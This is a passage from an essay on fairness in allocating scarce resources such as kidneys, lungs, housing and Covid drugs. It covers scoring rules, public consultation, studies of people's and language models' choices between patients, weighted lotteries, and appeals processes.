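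The lunchtime speaker was Clive Grawe, a 54-year-old traffic engineer with an inherited kidney disease. He ran marathons and had looked after his kidneys for decades. He argued that the plan would punish him for not having needed a transplant when he was younger. Others objected too, and OPTN dropped the plan.

Accounts differ on why the plan was dropped. Robinson gives much of the credit to objections like Grawe's. The 2012 proposal lists more practical reasons: the calculation was too complex, and a patient's place could change so much from one kidney to the next that hospitals could not keep everyone ready for surgery. Both explanations may be true. Better software might solve the practical problems, and then the plan could return, but it would not answer Grawe's objection.

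The next plan, in 2011, gave priority to patients within 15 years of the donor's age. OPTN abandoned it after lawyers warned that it might count as age discrimination. OPTN adopted the third plan, which gives the fifth of adults with the longest expected survival priority for the best fifth of kidneys. Waiting time still largely determines who gets the other kidneys. It now counts from the first day of dialysis, even if the patient joins the list years later.

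The committee estimated survival from only four facts: age, time on dialysis, diabetes and any previous transplant. The formula puts two patients in the right order about 69 per cent of the time, only slightly less often than a model with every available factor, which does so about 71 per cent of the time.

The last round of public comment changed only details. Israni, Salkowski and colleagues (2014) list them in *New National Allocation Policy for Deceased Donor Kidneys in the United States*. For example, OPTN removed children from the survival ranking, which made room for about 700 more adults in the top fifth, and agreed to update scores daily. The forums had changed the principle several years earlier, while it was still undecided. A service that consults the public only on a finished draft should expect comments on the details.

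The final rule still shifted kidneys away from older people, though much less than the change Grawe had opposed. In simulations by Israni and colleagues, the share of kidneys going to patients aged 50 to 64 fell from 41 to 37 per cent, and the share going to those over 65 fell from 18 to 16 per cent. That is about 650 fewer transplants a year for people over 50. Friedewald, Samana and colleagues (2013) write in *The Kidney Allocation System* that without more donors, any change only shifts kidneys between groups.

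### What the delay cost

OPTN's board approved the rule in June 2013, and it took effect in December 2014, eleven years after the review began. People presumably lost years of life in the meantime, and the total is worth estimating.

Israni and colleagues projected that a year's transplants would yield 9,130 more years of life under the new rule, multiplying 11,000 transplants by a 0.83-year rise in the median recipient's survival. This probably overstates the gain, because the new rule gives more kidneys to younger people, who would also have lived longer on dialysis. When the same simulation compared recipients with candidates still on the waiting list, the gain was only 0.23 years each, or about 2,500 years in total. The number of people who died waiting hardly changed.

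If the simulation was right, between 2,500 and 9,000 years of life were therefore lost for each year of delay. Smith, Schnitzler and colleagues (2016) estimated that the new rule also cut the lifetime cost of care by $2,090 per listed patient, so the delay cost some money too.

It would be unfair to blame public debate for eleven times these figures, because nobody had designed this rule in 2004. The first plan to be ready would have gained more years of life, but it would have taken away about half the kidneys that went to people of Grawe's age. Perhaps 3,600 to 13,000 years of life were lost in the last 17 months, after the board had voted.

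OPTN could have avoided part of the delay. Three regional organisations had been piloting the counting of waiting time from the start of dialysis since 2006. The rest of the country waited another eight years for that change because it was tied to the dispute about age. A service could adopt the parts of a reform that are ready while it debates the rest.

### A score for lungs

The kidney rule has hard edges. A patient just inside the top fifth for expected survival has priority for the best kidneys, and a patient just outside it does not. OPTN has been trying to replace such categories with a composite allocation score, which adds up points for everything that counts, as OPTN (2024) explains. Lungs came first, in March 2023. A patient can score up to 100 points:

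| What counts | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Urgency: expected survival over the next year without a transplant | 25 |
| Expected survival over five years with one | 25 |
| Being a child | 20 |
| Blood type that makes a match harder | 5 |
| Antibodies that make a match harder | 5 |
| Height that makes a match harder | 5 |
| Having once been a living organ donor | 5 |
| Travel efficiency | 5 |
| Closeness to the donor hospital | 5 |

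OPTN's lung committee began choosing the weights with the analytic hierarchy process. People compare two considerations at a time and say how much more important one is than the other, and the method finds the weights that best fit their answers. If they thought urgency and survival were equally important, and each five times as important as height, the weights would be in the ratio 25 to 25 to 5. The committee then ran simulations to see who would gain and lose, adjusted the weights, and put them out for public comment before the board voted.

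The table makes the point values easy to dispute. A child with 5 points for urgency comes ahead of an adult with 24, if they are otherwise equal. Someone who thinks this favors children too much can propose lowering the points for being a child to 15. This openness has already been useful. After the launch, patients with blood type O turned out to be getting fewer transplants, and OPTN changed how it awarded blood-type points within seven months.

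The weights can still be misleading. Urgency is worth up to 25 points, but if nearly every patient scored 2 or 3, it would make little difference to most rankings. Readers need to know how the points are spread among real patients as well as the maximum.

It also matters who makes the comparisons. When OPTN began the same work for kidneys, 431 people "from across the transplant community" took part in early 2022, according to OPTN (2022). They had chosen to take part, and more than 90,000 people were waiting for a kidney. The committee treated their answers as a starting point and later worked with MIT researchers to refine the policy, as OPTN (2025) describes. Using the answers as a starting point seems right. The kidney score is the one the federal government told OPTN to pause.

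### Housing in Los Angeles

Los Angeles County had about 75,000 homeless people in 2024 and nowhere near enough subsidised homes for them. For years its caseworkers used the VI-SPDAT, which gives each person a vulnerability score from 0 to 17. It asks about drug use, violence, mental illness and selling sex, and a person who admits to more of these gets more points. Black people tended to score lower than white people, although they were heavily over-represented among the homeless. A likely reason is that people who have had bad experiences with officials are less willing to tell them such things. The score was supposed to measure vulnerability, but it partly measured trust in the interviewer. (It also rewarded lying, and Das notes reports from Los Angeles that people did lie.)

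The local homelessness authority worked with researchers from two universities in the city to redesign the questionnaire. Their advisers included caseworkers and people who had been homeless. The team rewrote questions that people found intrusive or confusing, and used public records to find out which answers predicted serious harm.

In this design, people decide what the score should predict and how to ask the questions, and the weights come from data. This division of labour is sensible when a service has settled on one aim, here housing the people most likely to come to harm. It would not work for the lung score, which has to balance several aims.

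Checking the result for fairness requires another value judgement, because someone has to decide which measure of fairness matters. Mashiat and colleagues studied homelessness records from another region and found that the same allocation could seem to favour households with children or households without them, depending on the measure. Suppose, for example, that families have a 40 per cent chance of staying housed with the worst service for them, 70 per cent with the one they get, and 90 per cent with the best. For single adults the figures are 50, 60 and 65 per cent. Families gain 30 percentage points over their worst option and single adults only 10, so the system seems to favour families. But families fall 20 points short of their best option and single adults only 5, so it also seems to favour single adults.

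In the Russell Sage Foundation interview *RSF Author David G. Robinson Discusses His New Book*, Robinson recalls that Virginia Eubanks, who studies automated public services, objected to the Los Angeles system, arguing that the city needed more beds, not a fancier algorithm. This objection is much stronger for housing than for lungs, and a consultation that covers only the questionnaire excludes it.

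### Learning the weights from choices

All this takes years of meetings. Perhaps an institution could instead show people pairs of patients, ask which one they would treat, and use a model to estimate the weights from their answers.

Rachel Freedman and colleagues, a group of computer scientists and philosophers, tried this in 2020 for kidney exchanges, where patients swap willing donors. They first asked members of the public which facts about patients should count. They then described eight imaginary patients, who were 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily, and were either healthy apart from their kidneys or had skin cancer in remission. Each of 289 people chose between the patients in all 28 possible pairs.

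The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to turn such choices into weights. It gives each type of patient a number *p* and assumes that

chance of choosing *i* over *j* = *p<sub>i</sub>* / (*p<sub>i</sub>* + *p<sub>j</sub>*)

If one type of patient has a weight of 3 and another a weight of 1, people would be expected to choose the first three times out of four. Freedman and colleagues used the weights in an exchange algorithm, but only to choose between plans that produced the same number of transplants. In simulations, the weights mainly affected patients who were already hard to match.

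This design is cautious because it never reduces the total number of transplants, and because the public helped decide which facts should count before helping decide how much each should count. Its weakness is that people's choices between patients do not show their reasons. Someone might choose a 30-year-old over a 70-year-old because the younger patient has more years to gain, has lived fewer years, or probably has small children. Each reason leads to the same weight, so the hospital cannot tell the 70-year-old which one it acted on.

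Three of the same researchers later helped study what such models leave out. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans about who should get a kidney and asked them to explain their choices. Half of them used thresholds or other rules that a simple weighted sum cannot represent. For instance, someone might ignore a few drinks a week but give heavy drinking a lot of weight. Some narrowed the facts to the few they could handle, and others gave patients points. Six were unsure of some of their judgements, and four changed their minds during the interview.

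A better model could learn the thresholds. The changes of mind are a deeper problem, because the standard method assumes that people have settled preferences to discover. Robinson similarly first thought of public input as something to collect, but after studying the kidney debate he concluded that discussion had created many of the opinions. If so, a survey records what people think before they have heard from people like Grawe.

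A sample of 20 people is too small to show how common any of this is. But their views on AI fit the larger surveys. Thirteen thought it might be useful in allocating kidneys, and 17 wanted it used cautiously, with substantial human oversight.

Das describes a design that deals with some of these problems. Min Kyung Lee, who also led the snack experiment, worked with others on an algorithm for distributing donated food. Each participant built a model of their own views, and the models voted on each decision. Participants could at least check whether their own model represented them, which nobody can do with an average of 289 strangers' views.

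### Language models choosing between patients

Language models are trained on text containing a vast number of human opinions, so an institution might query a model instead of surveying people. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely such models match people's choices. It used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and R1, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. All of these models now have successors, which may choose differently.

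In one test the models faced 14 choices that people had made in an earlier study. The patients differed in age, drinking and number of dependants, and each model went through the set 60 times. The models mostly agreed with the majority when only age or only drinking differed. They disagreed with each other about dependants, and Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred patients with fewer dependants.

The models differed more when they had to weigh one fact against another. When choosing among the eight patients from the kidney exchange study, people generally cared more about age than about drinking, but would sometimes pass over a young patient who drank heavily and had had cancer. Both DeepSeek models chose the younger patient every time. Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker. Two other Gemini models ranked the patients in the same order as people did. A hospital that switched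 suppliers could therefore change its allocation policy without anyone deciding to.

A third test used harder cases, on which people disagree, and the models' choices often differed from the majority's. The models gave more weight to years of life gained and to the hours a patient would work after the transplant, while people gave more weight to waiting time and obesity. For many models, no other factor outweighed a patient's record of serious crimes.

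The models' answers were also much more uniform than people's. In the 14 choices, 17.3 per cent of people's answers went against the majority. Across the eight models reported, the figure ranged from 0.2 per cent for Llama 3.3 to 6.2 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku. When Dickerson and colleagues offered a coin flip as a third option, people chose it fairly often, but the models hardly ever did. Rewording the option, for example as "I need more information", made little difference for most models.

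Dickerson and colleagues see the uniformity as a risk to legitimacy because it hides reasonable disagreement. They are partly right, but the 17.3 per cent reflects disagreement between people, and one person asked 60 times might be as consistent as Llama. Patients also want consistency. If a hospital imitated the public by using a minority view for every sixth patient, that patient would have good reason to complain. The main danger is that a confident answer looks like the only defensible one, so nobody asks what the alternative was.

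Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on examples, partly fixed this. The researchers took 40 choices from each of 132 people, fine-tuned four smaller open models on 30 of each person's choices, and tested the models on the other ten. The models correctly predicted 54 to 58 per cent of the choices before fine-tuning, barely better than guessing, and 69 to 77 per cent afterwards.

The language models also learned to flip coins, but usually not in the cases where people did. More than 60 per cent of their coin flips came where the person had chosen a patient, and they did not flip in more than three quarters of the cases where the person had. A decision tree, a much simpler model that sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, predicted 78 per cent of the choices when it had no coin-flip option, so a hospital that did want to copy these people's choices would not need a language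 model.

### Whether the majority's answer is enough

Suppose a newer model matched the public perfectly. Would its rankings meet the relevance condition?

A majority can act on bad reasons, as the Seattle dialysis committee did. Robinson recounts that a public backlash closed it. The studies that Dickerson and colleagues drew on asked people to compare patients by dependants, working hours and criminal record, although most respondents in the British liver survey had called a criminal record irrelevant. A model that ignores dependants departs from the majority view in this study, but it may be closer to what a fair-minded person could justify to a patient without children.

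The result of a vote may lack a good reason even when every voter has one. In the two-bed example, suppose a third of the public favours ranking by urgency, a third by gain, and a third by survival with a bed. If they vote on each pair of patients, B comes first, followed by C, D and A. This is the ranking by gain, although two thirds of the voters reject gain as the principle. A model trained on these votes would appear to have the public's endorsement, but if the hospital told A that people think gain is what matters, that would be false.

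Public opinion is still useful once a service has ruled out the irrelevant facts. Fair-minded people could accept a weight of either 20 or 22 per cent on urgency, and the public's preference after some discussion is a better guide than a programmer's arbitrary choice. OPTN used the comparisons to suggest weights that a committee then had to defend. A learned model could do the same. It could also help a committee notice where its rule departs from what most people would do, and ask whether the rule or the people are mistaken. It should not set the weights directly, because then nobody would have to defend them.

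### Whether people must take part

Daniels and Sabin's four conditions do not require the public to help write the rule. Robinson thinks the public should help, for the usual democratic reason that people who have to live under a rule should have a voice in setting it. Arneson would value participation only as a means to a better rule.

Participation was certainly a useful means in Dallas. The analysts had produced the chart, but a 54-year-old with failing kidneys had to explain what was wrong with it. For questions of prediction, participation is probably only a means.

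The weights between aims are different, because the hospital has to explain to D why it was entitled to choose them. Participation, or at least representation, is part of that explanation, as well as a way to reach a better rule. This supports a separate but limited requirement, which is met if people in D's position had a real part in the decision or a body answerable to them made it, even if D did not take part.

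OPTN partly meets this requirement. In a talk for Data & Society, Robinson explains that patients, donors and their families must hold at least a quarter of the seats on its board. This gives them a say, but the other members can outvote them. By his account, the kidney debate ended when people had been "worn down" enough to accept a compromise they had helped to make, and he does not claim that they reached consensus. Such a compromise may be as much as a fair process can achieve when some of the people involved will die without a kidney.

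Taking part is also a burden. A patient on dialysis spends about 12 hours a week attached to a machine, so the ones who can fly to an airport hotel for a day are not typical. Robinson contrasts this with public budget meetings in Brazil, where organisers had success providing childcare and food. The transplant network did produce charts and plain-language summaries, which helped because most patients could not have worked out the effects of a formula themselves.

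Participants can also spend ten years debating the wrong question. Robinson found that the kidney debate hardly mentioned geography, although waiting times differed more than twofold between groups of states. Patients could attend the meeting in Dallas, but the zones used to allocate kidneys were not on the agenda. In November 2017 Miriam Holman, a New Yorker who needed a lung, sued because lungs from nearby New Jersey went first to patients there. Within days the network had replaced its lung zones with circles around the donor's hospital. The kidney zones lasted until 2021.

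## Near ties and the case for drawing lots

Suppose the hospital has consulted everyone it should and decided to rank patients by gain. It now has only one free bed. Its model predicts that the bed would raise B's chance of survival by 40 percentage points and C's by 39, so B gets it. C agrees that gain is what matters and that the hospital was entitled to choose that rule, but doubts that a one-point difference is a good enough reason to refuse someone.

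If the model's estimates are typically off by five points in either direction, independently for each patient, choosing B over C would pick the patient who would gain more only about 56 per cent of the time, slightly better than the 50 per cent expected from a coin toss.

### Equal claims and equal chances

The best-known argument for tossing a coin comes from the philosopher John Broome. Piller's *Treating Broome Fairly* sets out and defends his theory of fairness. In Broome's theory, a person has a claim to a good if others owe it to that person, rather than merely having some reason to provide it. Fairness requires an institution to satisfy claims in proportion to their strength, so people with equal claims should get equal amounts.

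Nobody can divide a bed. If B and C had exactly equal claims, the only perfectly fair course would be to leave the bed empty, which would be absurd. A draw is the next best thing. One patient still gets everything and the other nothing, but the hospital has at least given them the same chance. (This is less generous to lotteries than pure procedural justice, in which an honest draw makes its result completely fair.)

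Broome then extends the argument to near ties. If C deserved an equal chance when the claims were equal, it seems implausible that C should have no chance once C's claim falls slightly short. So he favours a weighted lottery, in which a stronger claim gets a better chance.

The philosopher Brad Hooker objected that this goes wrong when one claim is much stronger than the other. If you need a medicine to save your life and I need it to save my little finger, I should not have even one chance in a thousand of getting it. Piller replies that Broome's theory does not recommend a draw in such a case, because giving me the medicine would be much more unfair than giving it to you without one. Lazenby (2014), in *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries*, argues more strictly that any fairness a lottery adds counts only after fairness in the outcome, so even a slightly stronger claim should win. This view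 is reasonable if the hospital knows how strong the claims are, but it is harder to accept when the difference between them is smaller than the error in measuring them.

In *Kamm on fairness*, Broome (1998) discusses a rescuer who can save either five people or one. He argues that tossing a coin would be the fair way to choose, but that the rescuer should save the five anyway because the greater good outweighs the unfairness. The hospital therefore needs to know how much good it would give up by drawing lots.

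### The price of a draw

The table gives each patient's chance of getting the bed under four rules. The weighted lottery uses the predicted gains as weights. They add up to 144, so B's chance is 40/144, or 28 per cent.

| Rule for one bed | A | B | C | D | Expected survivors over 100 nights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest gain | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 135.0 |
| Coin toss between B and C | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 134.5 |
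| Weighted lottery | 21% | 28% | 27% | 24% | 131.4 |
| Equal lottery | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 131.0 |

The coin toss leads to one extra death in 200 nights. The weighted lottery leads to about seven, which is hardly better than a lottery that ignores the predictions. The gains are fairly close together, so weighting the lottery in proportion to them gives every patient nearly the same chance.

The hospital could use steeper weights, but it would have to explain why. It would also have to specify what the patients have a claim to, which Piller accepts is left open by Broome's theory. If patients have a claim to be rescued from danger, D's is the strongest of the four. Kirkpatrick and Eastwood argue that the weights Broome's theory requires are almost impossible to calculate, and conclude that fairness does not demand proportional lotteries. This difficulty is a serious problem for a lottery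 among all four patients, but a much smaller one for a lottery between B and C, whose chances would be close to even on any sensible weighting.

### Why predictions strengthen the case

Broome wrote about claims in general. In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) accept his argument and add three that apply when a model estimates the claims.

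The simplest argument for drawing lots is that the estimates are uncertain. A model's estimates depend only on recorded facts about a person, and people with the same recorded facts often turn out differently. In a standard American census dataset for predicting income, 95 per cent of people share their recorded characteristics with both high earners and low earners. If a service always follows the predictions, people whose estimates are too low have no chance of being chosen.

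Equally accurate models can disagree about individuals. Retraining a model on a different sample of the same records may hardly change its overall accuracy, yet move some people above the cut-off and others below it. Computer scientists call this predictive multiplicity. Jain and colleagues propose measuring it and using the result to set the odds in a lottery. Everyone selected by all versions of the model gets a place. The service then draws lots for the remaining places among people selected by only some versions, with chances that depend on how many versions selected them. If six of the hospital's 11 versions put B first and five put C first, B would have a 6 in 11 chance of the bed and C a 5 in 11 chance.

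One study tried this on Swiss unemployment records from 2003, aiming to give places on job programmes to the quarter of people most likely to stay out of work for at least a year. The researchers trained 11 versions of each type of model, each on a different half of the training data.

| Type of model | Places the versions disagreed about | Places going to people who stayed unemployed, without a draw | With a draw |
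|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 14.0% | 63.1% | 62.9% |
| Random forest (many decision trees combined) | 32.2% | 64.3% | 64.1% |
| Single decision tree | 73.7% | 62.9% | 61.5% |

Nearly three quarters of the places depended on which version of the model the service happened to train when it used a single decision tree. That share fell to about one in seven with logistic regression, which is similar in type to the formulas that rank liver patients. A service can therefore avoid much of the arbitrariness by choosing a stable model, and should do so before it starts drawing lots.

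The last argument Jain and colleagues make is about people whom everyone refuses. Suppose 100 equally qualified people apply to four employers, each of which can interview 25. If all four use the same model, the same 25 people get every interview and the other 75 get none. If each employer draws lots separately, about 32 get none. Jain and colleagues note that over 60 per cent of Fortune 100 companies use the same vendor's hiring tools. In one of their simulations, with three or more decision-makers, giving up 2 per cent of the expected benefit cut the share of people refused everywhere by more than 20 per cent.

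This argument is strong for jobs and housing, where someone just below the line may stay there for years. It is much weaker for C, who is unlikely to survive long enough to compete for many more beds. Liver patients fall in between, because the computer ranks them again for every liver. But drawing lots does not correct a bad target variable. If NHSBT had drawn lots among patients near the top of its list, a few younger people might have received livers sooner, but the five-year cap would still have placed other younger patients too low.

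Jain and colleagues also accept Hooker's point about very unequal claims, and suggest a partial lottery. For example, a service with 100 places could give 50 to the people with the highest scores and draw lots among the next 100 for the other 50. On the Swiss data, this reduced the benefit by 0.8 per cent.

They go too far in suggesting that the loss may be an illusion because the scores are uncertain. If the estimates are right on average, choosing B over C still saves one more life per hundred nights, however noisy each estimate is. In all three rows of the table, the draw did slightly worse. The hospital could also follow the average of its 11 versions, which would usually be a better guide than any one of them. But uncertainty does weaken C's reason to accept the refusal, because "You would have gained less" may be false and the hospital has no way to check.

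### Pennsylvania's lotteries

In the spring of 2020, there was not enough of the antiviral drug remdesivir for everyone in hospital with Covid. The Pennsylvania Department of Health's *Ethical Allocation Framework for Emerging Treatments of COVID-19* asked hospitals to give every eligible patient a chance. It ruled out a completely random lottery, because that would do nothing to save more lives or reduce inequality, and gave a weighted lottery as an example hospitals could follow.

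A patient's basic chance was the number of courses of the drug divided by the number of eligible patients. The hospital multiplied it by 1.25 for people from the most deprived areas and for essential workers, by 1.5 for people who were both, and by 0.5 for people likely to die within a year from another illness. With 25 courses for 100 patients, the chances ranged from 13 to 38 per cent. Two witnesses watched staff draw a number from 1 to 100 for each patient. A patient with a 31 per cent chance got the drug if the number was 31 or lower.

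The arithmetic has a small flaw. If half the patients have a 31 per cent chance and the others 25 per cent, the hospital should expect to offer about 28 courses when it has only 25. The framework let hospitals recalculate the chances as they went along, which would help.

The University of Pittsburgh's health system, UPMC, ran the lottery at 23 hospitals between May and July 2020. According to RT Magazine, essential workers and patients from deprived areas made up 56 per cent of the patients and received 61 per cent of the drug. This modest shift is almost exactly what a 25 per cent advantage should produce.

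UPMC's second lottery, in December 2021, was for an antibody drug that protected people with weak immune systems. UPMC had 450 doses and more than 200,000 patients who might qualify. *Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce Supply of COVID-19 Monoclonal Antibody* (McCreary, Essien and colleagues, 2023) describes how a committee limited the first draw to the 10,834 patients at greatest risk and entered those from deprived areas twice. Patients from deprived areas won 29.1 per cent of the doses, compared with 16.6 per cent in simulations of an unweighted draw. Black patients won 9.1 per cent, compared with 7.1 per cent in the simulations.

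But only 125 of the 450 winners received the drug. Many declined it, and staff could not reach others by phone. Of the 41 Black patients who won, three were treated, compared with 118 of the 402 white patients. The lottery gave out chances fairly, and most of the remaining unfairness arose after the draw.

The system also prepared staff for the conversations that followed. *Design and Implementation of a Weighted Lottery* (McCreary, 2024) suggests telling a family who asks why a grandmother could not have remdesivir that the lottery did not select her. This answer is true, though it may sound cold. *Good reasons for losers* (Spiekermann, 2021) argues that an equal chance beforehand is not enough to justify a loss, and that it must also be possible to tell the loser truthfully that the result could easily have gone the other way. A doctor can tell C that after a draw, but after a ranking could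 only say that another version of the model might have chosen C, which would sound more like an admission of fault.

### Lives, dislike and queues

The strongest objection to drawing lots is that small differences add up. Half a life per hundred nights is a small loss for one hospital, but a country that made 10,000 such decisions a year would lose 50 people. Their deaths would matter as much as any others, even though no one could identify them.

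A draw between similar patients may offset those deaths because it is in effect a small randomised trial, which can reveal mistakes that retraining a model on its own results would only confirm. UPMC's researchers pointed out that their remdesivir lottery could show how well the drug worked. If drawing lots between patients like B and C exposed a fault in the model, it might save more lives than were lost through the draw, though nobody can promise this in advance.

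The public may also object to a lottery. Thomas, Roope and colleagues (2025), in *Lottery or Triage?*, asked 15,380 people in 14 countries about a clinic with 500 vaccines for 1,000 nurses. Half judged a lottery and half judged a committee of expert doctors. On a scale from 0 to 100, average agreement was 37 for the lottery and 61 for the committee. Support for the lottery ranged from 21 in Chile to 62 in India, and the committee had more support in every country.

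These people were not judging a tie, however. The question told them that the committee would pick the nurses it believed would benefit most, which implies that it could tell. An earlier experiment with Dutch students, which Thomas and colleagues describe, is more awkward for supporters of lotteries. Most of the students thought two patients equally deserving of a hospital bed, yet only 17 per cent chose to toss a coin. People may simply dislike leaving a life to chance, even when they can give no reason for choosing either patient. (Language models hardly ever choose the coin, so a hospital that used one to break ties would not find out that it had a tie.)

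This dislike matters, especially if it puts people off donating organs, but it does not show that a draw is unfair to C. A hospital should explain in advance why it draws lots, and should not make a nurse toss a coin at the bedside. In *Against tiebreaking arguments in priority setting*, Jølstad and Gustavsson (2023) favour lotteries for ties but worry about the moral stress that tossing a coin at the bedside would cause.

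Without a draw, hospitals often fall back on first come, first served. This tends to favor people with a car, a regular doctor and time to telephone, even though it seems neutral because nobody has to choose. Bariola, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *A Multicenter Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce COVID-19 Therapeutics*, make this objection to the many health systems that gave out Covid drugs this way. UPMC instead searched its records for everyone who qualified, which may have done as much for fairness as its lottery did.

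Weighted lotteries are not neutral either, so a service that uses one still has to defend its weights. Pennsylvania's weights favoured poorer areas, and Fox News quoted a critic who accused the state of a "redistributionist agenda". The state had published its reasons for favouring those areas.

### When to draw lots

A service should draw lots when it has no relevant reason left for choosing between two people. This is the best-supported use of lots, because a draw between people with equal claims sacrifices nothing, and even a utilitarian can accept it as a safeguard against favouritism. Many protocols use a tie-breaker such as age instead, which is how G could get the last ventilator ahead of E under the Pittsburgh protocol. Jølstad and Gustavsson ask why age should decide a tie if it counts for nothing otherwise. If age is a good reason, it belongs in the main score with a suitable weight;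 if not, it can hardly be a better way to settle the matter than a lottery.

The same requirement plausibly covers a near tie if equally accurate versions of the model disagree about the order and averaging them leaves no clear leader. The hospital then has no reason it could honestly give C for choosing B, even though B's score is slightly higher. Support for the requirement is weaker here, because an instrumentalist such as Arneson could still prefer the tiny expected gain from choosing B.

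If B's lead is small but appears in every version, the hospital may draw lots or follow the ranking. An even draw between two patients lowers the expected chance of survival by half the gap between them. A hospital willing to accept one extra death per hundred draws could therefore draw lots whenever the gap is two percentage points or less, which would include B and C but not B and D. Any such limit will leave somebody just outside it, so the hospital should choose the limit openly, as it would any other weight.

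Drawing lots is wrong when one person's claim is much stronger, or when the service could settle the matter by checking a blood result. It is also wrong when people are not competing for anything. Jain and colleagues give the example of criminal justice, where each defendant is entitled to a judgment on the evidence.

The draw has to be hard to manipulate, because anyone with a random number generator can rerun it until the patient they favor wins. Pennsylvania's instructions addressed this with simple steps. Two people watched each draw, someone wrote down the number, and each patient was entered only once unless the supply of the drug changed sharply.

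## Appeals and revision

A patient like D can challenge a refusal in four ways. D can say that the hospital used the wrong data, such as someone else's blood results. D can say that the data are right but the model's prediction is wrong. D can accept the prediction but say that the rule leaves out something that matters in D's unusual case. Or D can say that the rule is wrong for everyone.

Daniels and Sabin's appeals condition covers challenges to the data, the prediction and the rule, as well as requests for exceptions, but these need different people and different amounts of time. A nurse can check a blood result in minutes. Testing a prediction takes a specialist and often the records of many similar patients. Requests for exceptions need a panel that knows how it has treated other unusual cases. Only the body that made a rule can change it. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), an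 analysis of responses to an Australian consultation on AI ethics, found that most people who raised the subject wanted to use existing complaints bodies and human review. Few asked whether procedures designed to catch an official's mistakes would also catch a model's. An official's mistake may affect one person, but a model can repeat the same mistake for thousands of people, and each person's complaint looks like an isolated case.

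### When one appeal succeeds and someone else loses

An appeal over a scarce good can take it from someone who is not at the hearing. If one applicant wins an appeal for the last bed, the applicant who was assigned it loses it, whereas a successful tax appeal takes money from the treasury.

Suppose a service refuses 100 people, all of them appeal, and 10 of them should have had a place. A panel that judges 90% of cases correctly will uphold 9 of the 10 good appeals. It will also uphold 9 of the 90 bad ones, each of which takes a place from someone with a better claim. If upholding a bad appeal does as much harm as upholding a good one does good, the panel produces no net benefit. A panel that is right 99% of the time would correct about 10 mistakes and make about one. Appeals therefore do the most good where the panel can be nearly certain, which usually means complaints about data, or where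 it has relevant information that the model lacked.

People also differ in how readily they appeal. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) describes a survey of social media users whose posts a platform had removed. Of those who answered, 230 had appealed and 245 had not, some because they did not know how or expected no reply. In transplantation, the hospital usually files the appeal, which spares sick patients the paperwork but makes them depend on their doctor's persistence. *A scoping review of inequities in access to organ transplant* cites evidence that American liver patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, were less likely to receive extra priority for their symptoms.

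### The British liver panel

A British transplant centre can appeal to the National Appeals Panel if its patient does not meet the criteria for joining the liver list. Each of the seven centres except the one appealing has one vote, and four votes are enough. The panel normally decides within five working days, and centres must respond within 12 hours in super-urgent cases.

Between 2011 and 2020 the panel received 149 appeals. It approved 118 of the 139 adults and all 10 children. Most of the 19 adults it refused had cancers with a poor outlook. Of the adults it approved, 95 received a liver, and 90 per cent of these recipients survived for five years. The national figure is about 83 per cent for patients who have a first, non-urgent transplant for a standard reason. The appeal patients had a median age of 39, which probably helped, but there is little sign that the panel wasted livers.

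But the panel does not rule on anyone's score, so it could not have helped someone in Meredith's position. Fifteen appeals a year is also a small number, and nobody knows how many patients had a reasonable case that their centre decided not to send.

Appeals have repeatedly succeeded for some conditions, including acute intermittent porphyria, a rare metabolic disease. That is a good reason to add these conditions to the criteria, so that future patients don't need to appeal. Britain already has a standard route for patients with some symptoms that a score doesn't capture. According to *Evaluation and management of primary sclerosing cholangitis patients awaiting liver transplantation*, patients with itching that no treatment relieves can join the list under the category "variant syndrome" and are offered livers based on how long they have waited.

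### How American exceptions spread

A hospital can ask the American liver board to raise a patient's score, which would move the patient up the transplant list. The board exists because MELD scores don't reflect some dangers. For example, a patient with early liver cancer may have fairly normal blood results until the cancer has grown too far for a transplant. If the board refuses, the hospital can go back to the same reviewers, then to an appeals team, and finally to a national committee (Foutz, 2022, *National Liver Review Board Two Year Post-Acuity Implementation Report*). The appeals team has nine randomly chosen board members (OPTN, *Further Enhancements to the National Liver Review Board*).

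*MELD Exceptions and Rates of Waiting List Outcomes* (Massie, Caffo and colleagues) found that exceptions for reasons other than liver cancer rose from 7.0 per cent in 2002 to 13.5 per cent in 2008. From 2005, the odds of dying on the waiting list were less than half as high for patients with these exceptions as for patients with the same priority and no exception. The exceptions were meant to make up for what MELD missed, but they overcompensated.

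In May 2019 one national board replaced 11 regional ones. It worked from written guidance, and OPTN tied exception scores to the median score at which patients in the area were getting livers. Foutz compared the two years before this with two years from February 2020:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Adult transplants that went to patients with exceptions | 32% | 18% |
| Transplants per 100 patient-years, liver cancer exception | 70 | 57 |
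| Transplants per 100 patient-years, no exception | 49 | 71 |
| Median days to decide a request | 5.0 | 3.7 |

Afterwards, patients in the two groups died or were removed for being too sick at about the same rate, which is roughly what a fair exception should achieve. It is hard to say how much of the change the board caused, because OPTN also began sharing livers over wider areas in February 2020, and the pandemic started a few weeks later.

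The stricter system may have harmed some patients. Among those whose first request the board refused, the rate of death or removal for being too sick doubled, from 10 to 20 per 100 patient-years. A direct comparison of the two rates (18 events in 180 patient-years and 64 in 318) shows that chance alone would produce so large a difference about one time in a hundred. Foutz calls the increase statistically insignificant because the confidence intervals overlap, but two rates can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap. The pandemic could explain the increase, or the board could have refused some people who needed a liver sooner. Hospitals that filed a new request after a refusal succeeded 56 per cent of the time, so a patient whose doctor gave up after one attempt may have had a good case.

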